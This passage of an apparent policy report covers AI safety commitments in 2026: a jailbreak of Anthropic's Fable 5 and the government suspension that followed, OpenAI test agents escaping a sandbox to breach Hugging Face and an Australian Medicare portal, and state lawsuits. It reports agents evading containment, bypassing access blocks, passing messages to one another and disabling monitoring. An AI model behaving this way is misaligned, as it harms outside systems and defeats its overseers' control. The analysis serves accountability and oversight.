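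To make the tests fair, researchers should give red-teamers the same tools and time limit for every system, without telling them whether its developer is a signatory. Most red-teamers could guess the developer from a model's style, so a second team should check the results. If nobody breaks a system within, say, 40 hours, the researchers should record the time as "more than 40 hours" instead of dropping the system from the results. Some likely non-signatories, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models. The researchers should test these through the developer's own service, where the safeguards are still in place.

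The small number of companies limits what any such study could prove, and one unusual company could decide the outcome. Ten companies can be divided into eight signatories and two others in only 45 ways. Even if the real division produced the largest difference of all 45, a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

It may be too late to do this for the White House commitments. The Institute began testing in November 2023, after the first fifteen companies had signed, so researchers would need developers to restore old models along with their filters. The prospects are better for the Seoul commitments, because the Institute had been testing for six months when they were announced in May 2024. It could publish average results for signatories and non-signatories, provided each group was large enough that no company could be identified.

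Researchers could plan the study in advance around the Paris Call of November 2026, because some leading developers signed it and others did not. They could test models released before the signing while those models are still available, publish their method, and repeat the tests on each company's next models. If they found no effect, the loose wording of the Paris promises might be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about whether a stricter promise could work.

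## Case reports of failures in 2026

Case reports can show whether anyone noticed a failure in use, how soon the developer told the people affected, and whether the repair held. A controlled test cannot, because it ends when the model fails. Three failures from the summer of 2026 are documented in enough detail to follow from safeguard to repair. In the first, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In the other two, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and into an Australian government health portal.

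### The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers to stop people using it for cyberattacks. These are smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains that if a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would be told. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but also wrote at launch that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

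Within three days, the government had learned of a counterexample. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model and gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. By midnight, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer in the world, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

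Commerce's order covered only people who were neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, wherever they were. A German engineer in Berlin needed a licence, and so did a German on a work visa in Seattle, even one who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, which may send requests from staff in several countries through one account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that the order could cover this indirect use too. To be sure of excluding everyone the order covered, Anthropic had to shut off access worldwide, which Commerce had not ordered.

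Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

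The repair therefore made Fable 5 more reliable against one attack and less reliable for ordinary programmers. Anthropic gave a figure for the first effect but not the second, so outsiders cannot judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Customers had also lost the model completely for more than two weeks, a long outage for a business that had built a product on it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

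*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents two very different accounts of the finding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak and a handful of minor vulnerabilities.

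Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

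If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker who wanted the help that the Amazon researchers obtained, because other products on sale offered it. The government's better argument is that someone who had found a small gap in the safeguards might have widened it over the weekend. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a legal version of the government's argument, that officials who fear a capability is leaking abroad should stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

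That argument justifies a short suspension better than a long one, since a few days of testing could show whether the gap was widening. The government has not published its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, therefore favours the company.

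The two sides also had no common measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | The Amazon finding, from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives users much more than existing tools do | Low, on Anthropic's tests of other models |
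| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, if Anthropic is right that it was narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill and few attempts | Possibly high, because the request was a simple one |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to obtain | Uncertain, but probably higher after the publicity |

With such a table, each side would have had to say which row it disagreed about, and outside experts could have tested that point. The table would not have ended the dispute, because Anthropic could have stressed the first two rows and the government the last two, and Anthropic had not yet explained how to combine the scores.

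### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's lawyers know of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

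Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the order fits oddly with the two rules Commerce cited. One rule concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China. The order covered foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind. The other rule is closer to the government's concern, since it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

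Even if the models are controlled technology, a company needs an export licence only if it exports something. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Fable 5 would probably count. But a customer who asks the model a question receives an answer, not the weights or the code. The Commerce Department's export bureau wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

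The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

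Rozenshtein also considers whether some of a model's answers might count as technology under export rules, which define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. If so, the rules would support a ban on those answers. They would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the argument again depends on severity. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that current law does not cover it.

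Rozenshtein thought the order's legal authority was plausible, writing three days after it was issued and before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, which examines the published text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once Anthropic restored the models, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is partly advocacy.

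### Fast, and without a standard

The order shows that the government can apply existing law to a new model within days, but also that it did so without a stated standard. The speed and the lack of a standard are connected. Commerce could move quickly because an "is informed" letter needs no public consultation and, as Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties questioned this approach. Representative Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained of policy made through private letters to single companies.

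A standard would have helped Anthropic do what the government wanted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had to infer from other evidence which behaviour to fix. Rival developers could see that a model had been withdrawn because of a jailbreak, but not whether a similar jailbreak in their own products would have the same result. Anthropic argued that applying the same test to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

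The order also did not match the fault, because a jailbreak works for anyone who types it, and an American criminal could have used this one as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied fully while leaving the weakness open to more than 300 million Americans. The fix came from the negotiation that followed, in which the government had something to offer in return.

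The settlement leaves the same gap. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal. The penalty is much larger than for breaking the 2023 promises, since Anthropic could lose a flagship product overnight, but the company can't plan around it without knowing what would trigger it.

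### The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI also restricted access to a model that month, saying the government had asked it to. On 26 June, it announced GPT-5.6 as a "limited preview" for a small group of trusted partners. About 20 partners received access while CAISI tested the model, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits by 8 July.

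OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell below the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. So the government's limits were tighter than the company's rules required. They also went beyond the executive order of 2 June, which set out a voluntary system for showing models to the government before release. Officials had not yet built that system.

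The comparison weakens but doesn't remove the suspicion that the administration restricted only Anthropic, a company it had quarrelled with. OpenAI had to delay a general release, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government planned no similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities.

It also shows that companies may be under pressure to accept "voluntary" requests. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government took a competitor's models off the market. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Lutnick spoke of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic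 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised to run such tests under the White House commitments of 2023. It ran this one in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep agents away from the public internet, and switched off some of the safeguards its products use so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. This left the sandbox as the main barrier between the agents and outside systems. None of the eight White House commitments covers how to contain a model during a test.

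The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that other people had left exposed online and used some to get into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes the break-in to the models' attempts to solve their test. METR, which studied the episode with another research organisation, Redwood Research, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

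The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August contains a chronology that is more damaging than the escape itself:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a cyber test; they decide it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the software service, and take it offline |
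| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

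Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did, and had contained it and gone to the police by the time OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had already had evidence of similar behaviour for weeks. In early July its staff fixed the flaw they had found, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents were passing messages to one another, and the tests were running again two days later. Fixing one flaw at a time does little good if the agents keep looking for others, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company now regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

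This account depends heavily on OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the 91 pages they wrote leave out the warnings of May and June and OpenAI's response. The missed warnings in the chronology are credible because a company has little reason to invent them, but it is harder to know whether there were others.

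OpenAI plans to tighten containment, increase monitoring, train models to be less inclined to behave this way, and create a central process for responding to incidents. It also paused some training. Containment failed again on 20 September, less than four weeks after the report, when another agent queried an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the episode within days, so detection may have improved more than prevention.

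OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the attack. That may be true, and it matters to customers. But those safeguards did not protect Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in this episode and had not agreed to take part in a test.

### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. This agent, too, lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to certain information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*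 quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying, "There were blocks which were clearly coming back".

The agent read internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the portal holds aggregate statistics. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". By comparison, a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people.

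The case became a scandal because of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out, in order, the emails and texts that the government later tabled in parliament. They show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the interval validating and investigating the facts (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*).

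The message went to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it about 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and informed the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. For almost three months, OpenAI, whose agent had caused the breach, had been the only organisation with any record of it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

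OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of finding suspicious activity. Hugging Face had already announced an attack and called in the police, so OpenAI's part might have come out anyway, whereas nobody was looking in Australia. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and verifying one event in a vast archive takes longer than matching an attack already in the news. Still, the formula for when a company keeps a promise would predict slower disclosure in Australia, because detection was much less likely there.

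No voluntary commitment clearly forbade the delay. Neither the White House promise to share information nor the later Paris Call sets a deadline for telling the owner of a computer that a company's agent has broken into it.

Australia prohibits unauthorised access to computers, so criminal law applied in principle, and the government's taskforce is considering whether an offence occurred. Such offences usually depend on what a person intended, which makes them hard to apply when the company says its model "took actions we did not intend". The taskforce is also reviewing whether current law suits AI agents, and the government now has more reason to introduce the AI safety legislation it is considering for 2027.

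Services Australia worked on fixing the vulnerability, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to a better-protected government site. These measures protect one set of statistics, but only OpenAI could stop the same agent from breaking into another old website.

### Whether OpenAI is unusual

Two of the three cases involve OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the company disclosed six other instances of misbehaving agents in mid-September. But Anthropic's models also reached other organisations' systems during tests that year. The two companies use different models and testing arrangements, so the problem is unlikely to lie in one company's engineering alone.

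Disclosure also depends on how hard a company searches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A developer that never reviewed its records would have no such breach to report, even if its agents had behaved the same way.

### Counting incidents

One failure is enough to disprove a general claim, such as that a developer's sandbox keeps agents off the internet. A detailed report can also show what went wrong. OpenAI's chronology, for example, shows that staff saw several warnings and let the tests resume. But a case report can't show how often a failure happens. The same report could come from an agent that breaks into a website once in a hundred tasks or once in a hundred million.

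OpenAI's review comes closer than most evidence of this kind to giving a failure rate, because it includes a rough number of runs ("billions"). The six September cases plus the Hugging Face and Medicare cases make about eight. If "billions" means two billion, that is one disclosed case per 250 million runs, which sounds very safe.

The figure would be badly misleading. In many of those runs, the agent may have had no tools, or no obstacle to get around, so a break-in could not have happened. A fairer calculation would count only the runs in which an agent with network access met a refusal. The review may also have missed cases. The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. The Hugging Face breach was one incident, or two if the other service that the agents entered counts separately, or about 700 if each participating agent does.

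Public incident databases have the same difficulty, and they also don't record the number of runs. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, mostly from the press, and groups those about the same event. Its entries are useful for finding cases and comparing their causes, but totals are harder to interpret because they depend on how many people use AI and how closely journalists cover it. If recorded incidents rose by half in a year while use doubled, the rate per use would have fallen by a quarter, even though the higher total would make AI look less reliable.

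Recent totals are also incomplete. A database compiled on 9 September would have omitted the Medicare breach, which had happened almost twelve weeks earlier. Each entry counts once regardless of severity, so a disputed jailbreak with no known victim would count as much as the theft of 12.9 million people's health records.

Developers could supply much of the missing data by publishing how many times their agents met a refusal, how often the agents tried to get around it and how often they succeeded, using the same definitions for every model. OpenAI already has many of these records for its own tests, since its staff went through them to find the Medicare breach.

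## Government lawsuits under consumer protection and nuisance law

An attorney general can demand records that a developer has chosen not to publish. By late September 2026, OpenAI had publicly described about eight cases in which its agents misbehaved. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had been investigating the Hugging Face breach, sued the company. His office says OpenAI admitted to it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The cases governments have finished are much smaller and concern companies accused of exaggerating the accuracy of their AI products.

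### How a promise becomes enforceable

The law on deception requires a company to tell the truth about how it tests its models, though it doesn't require the company to test them. For example, if a developer's website says, "An independent team tests every model for two weeks before release", releasing a model after three days of testing would make that statement false.

An enforcer first works out what a reasonable customer would take a company's claim to mean, then shows that this meaning is false or misleading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also counts a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable evidence for it when making it. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect whether people buy or use the product. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and it does not have to prove that a customer lost money.

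Under consumer protection law, enforcers have a harder case against a promise about the future than against a description of current practice, such as a privacy policy. "We will test every model" is not a false statement if the company intends to do it, even if it later fails to. A company that signed the White House commitments is therefore most exposed to a lawsuit when it turns them into a claim about a product, for example by telling business customers that outside experts have red-teamed its latest model.

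The wording matters as much as the tense, as these invented examples show:

| What a company might write | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Almost nothing |
| "We test our models rigorously" | Proof that the company hardly tested them |
| "An independent team tests every model for two weeks" | One model released after three days |
| "Our safeguards block 99% of known jailbreaks" | Test results well below 99% |

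Lawyers call boasts like the one in the top row puffery, and courts assume that reasonable customers do not rely on them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). The complaint contrasts a similar statement, OpenAI's aim of "safe and beneficial" AI, with how little the company reveals about its models. To prove that phrase false, the FTC would first have to establish what level of safety "safe" means. Much of the language in safety frameworks is just as hard to disprove.

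A lawyer asked to approve either of the bottom two statements in the table has good reason to suggest one of the top two instead. A company that publishes a precise figure takes on more legal risk than a rival that publishes nothing, even though its customers are better informed. Other pressures encourage disclosure. Business customers may insist on figures, leaving out an important fact can itself be deceptive, and a statute can require companies to publish. Nobody seems to have measured how often fear of a deception case has weakened a safety promise. Developers have loosened their pledges to pause, but competition is enough to explain that.

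### Claims about accuracy

Three companies settled cases in which the dispute was about how well an AI product worked:

| Company and product | What it claimed | What the enforcer alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text in independent tests | FTC order, final in August 2025 |
| Evolv, an AI weapons scanner | Finds weapons while ignoring harmless items | Missed a seven-inch knife at a school; later had a 50% false alarm rate there | Settlement with the FTC, November 2024 |
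| Pieces Technologies, software that summarises hospital patients' records | Fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 | Figure probably inaccurate; no alternative given | Settlement with Texas, September 2024 |

No court tested these allegations at trial, and Pieces denied that it had done anything wrong.

The gap between claimed and tested accuracy is clearest for Workado. Out of 100 blog posts, a detector that was 98% accurate would misjudge two, one that was 53% accurate would misjudge 47, and a coin toss would misjudge about 50. The FTC said Workado had built its detector on a model trained only to classify academic writing. The detector might therefore have done much better on essays than on blog posts, which is a good reason to ask what kind of text a company used in its tests.

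Evolv's scanner shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. According to the FTC, a student was stabbed at school with a knife that the scanner had missed. The school then made the scanner more sensitive, and false alarms followed. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more attacks but flagged more harmless coding requests.

Very few companies could support the severe-error rate that Pieces advertised, because demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Texas did not publish a rate of its own, so hospitals learned that the advertised rate was doubtful but not what the true rate was.

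None of the three companies paid a fine. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for customers in court. A company that breaks an FTC order can be fined over $50,000 per violation. In the formula for when a company keeps its promises, the penalty *S* is therefore small for a first deceptive claim and much larger for breaking an order.

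The settlements also required better evidence or disclosure rather than better products. Workado must have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim and had to email its customers about the order, but it could delete the 98% figure and keep selling the same detector. Pieces must explain how it calculates any figures it advertises and warn hospitals of its software's known limitations. Evolv's settlement probably gave the company the most reason to improve its product, because it let some schools cancel their contracts.

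### The reversal on Rytr

In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled an order against another AI company, Rytr. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce a detailed product review from a few words of instruction. In 2024, the FTC had accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering the review writer. When the FTC cancelled the order, it said that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

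The FTC had objected to what customers might do with Rytr's product, and nobody had accused Rytr of lying about it. The reversal therefore does not protect a company that publishes a false accuracy figure. But the FTC acted under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also required it to review its other earlier orders for burdens on AI.

The other settlements look more secure. The FTC finalized its order against Workado a month after the plan appeared, which suggests that its new leaders still object to false figures. The commission canceled Rytr's order by a vote, but it would need a judge's agreement to cancel Evolv's settlement, which was made in federal court. Texas's agreement with Pieces lasts five years and does not depend on federal policy. Still, a company considering a doubtful claim now has some reason to hope that a future commission will forgive it.

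### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's case is much more ambitious than these, because it concerns how a company develops and tests its models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the state's Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

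In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI in fact removed safeguards from these models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and violated its own internal policies.

OpenAI's chronology of the breach supports part of this. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the attack, yet the company let the cyber tests resume, which is hard to reconcile with "constant oversight". But the outcome may depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the state paraphrases in its introduction. Bonta's office also says OpenAI promised "appropriate safeguards", and the company could answer that its safeguards were appropriate but failed.

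The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its safeguards insufficient. That is harder to prove, since OpenAI says the leaders who handled incidents did not understand that the agents were passing messages to one another. But the deception claim does not depend on what OpenAI knew, because the Unfair Competition Law requires the state to show only that members of the public were likely to be deceived.

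OpenAI might also argue that its statements about research were not material to its customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may not care how the company contains an unreleased model, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its systems probably does, because a developer that cannot control agents in its own laboratory may not be able to control them elsewhere.

The state's account also differs from OpenAI's on how the company learned that it had lost control. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, the company found suspicious activity on its own systems and then told Hugging Face. Both accounts could be partly right, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack publicly, but a court may have to decide how much OpenAI discovered on its own.

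### Unsafe testing as a nuisance

Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that OpenAI's tests let agents into other people's systems, and that the potential harm of unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online outweighs its benefit to society. Bonta's office adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

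Courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. In 2017, a California appeals court held three former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them.

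OpenAI would struggle to use that last argument, since it was running the agents itself when they broke into Hugging Face. It could more plausibly say that the attack harmed one private company rather than the public, and that a break-in that ended in July is not a continuing nuisance. Bonta's office tries to answer both points by citing the 80 losses of control, along with attacks on code repositories, public websites and foreign government databases. Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If most of them ended inside OpenAI's own network, they are weaker evidence of harm to the public.

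The case also involves a conflict between preventing harm during tests and learning what models can do. OpenAI switched off safeguards to find out the worst its models could do, and the White House commitments ask companies to test for dangerous cyber abilities. If a court ruling made such tests too expensive, developers could end up knowing less about their models. However, the state is not asking for an end to testing, and tests with better containment would keep most of their value.

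### What California wants

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition, and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. The state has named two OpenAI entities so far. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $5 billion if it counted a million customers who had read a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

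A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could do more for reliability than a payment, because the company would have to comply before the next failure. Such an order would be difficult to write, though. An order to fix the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July could be out of date by the time it took effect, because agents can look for new flaws. A requirement that an outside monitor approve the containment for each high-risk test would stay useful for longer.

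It is unclear whether the case involves SB 53, the California statute that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The front page of the complaint does not cite it, and International Business Times UK describes only the claims for unfair competition and nuisance. But a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another law, so the state could use SB 53 without making it a separate claim. The allegation that OpenAI did not follow its own policies would fit that argument.

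### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated. It says the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about.

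Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups brought a private case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over losses of control. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly submitted to the Philadelphia police. The groups rely on the same statute as Bonta, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

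Other companies have had similar failures. This is a weak defence in court, but it matters for reliability across the industry because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. In Han and colleagues' model, slowing down a single team can let a careless rival win the race, so California would need to pursue other developers with similar failures or persuade them to follow the same rules.

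The case may also discourage openness. Bonta relies on OpenAI's own warnings about AI cyberattacks, which go back almost ten years. The Associated Press reports that he also cites the company's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyer could conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also holds OpenAI's secrecy against it, and a court could reward openness by ordering smaller penalties when a company reported incidents promptly.

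### Florida and the other states

Florida's case is closer to ordinary reliability. On 1 June 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

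*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contrasts ChatGPT's marketing with its errors. It cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable" and that the advertisements do not mention it can be wrong.

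Uthmeier's main figure for that charge comes from an international study by public broadcasters, which found errors in about 45% of AI answers to questions about the news. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the figure combines results from four assistants and counts poor sourcing as well as false statements. About 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems. Neither figure is an error rate for ChatGPT alone, and neither measures how well it performs on a farm.

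OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's warning to users that it can make mistakes. This helps the company, but a warning that customers see only after an advertisement has attracted them does not always correct a misleading claim. Altman's phrase is harder to judge, because a court could treat it as puffery or as a claim that GPT-5 performs as well as people with doctorates.

Florida also alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. These allegations are much more serious than a mistaken answer about the news, and they raise difficult questions of causation. They also make Florida's nuisance claim more like the opioid cases than California's, because they concern what happened after people started using a product.

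The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) reports that Uthmeier wants OpenAI permanently banned from misrepresenting or failing to disclose ChatGPT's risks. OpenAI could obey such an order by adding warnings to its advertisements without making ChatGPT more accurate. The negligence and strict liability claims could give the company more reason to improve the product, because it might have to pay again if the same failures continued.

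By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. They accuse the company of harming children and of deceiving adults with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

### What companies changed under investigation

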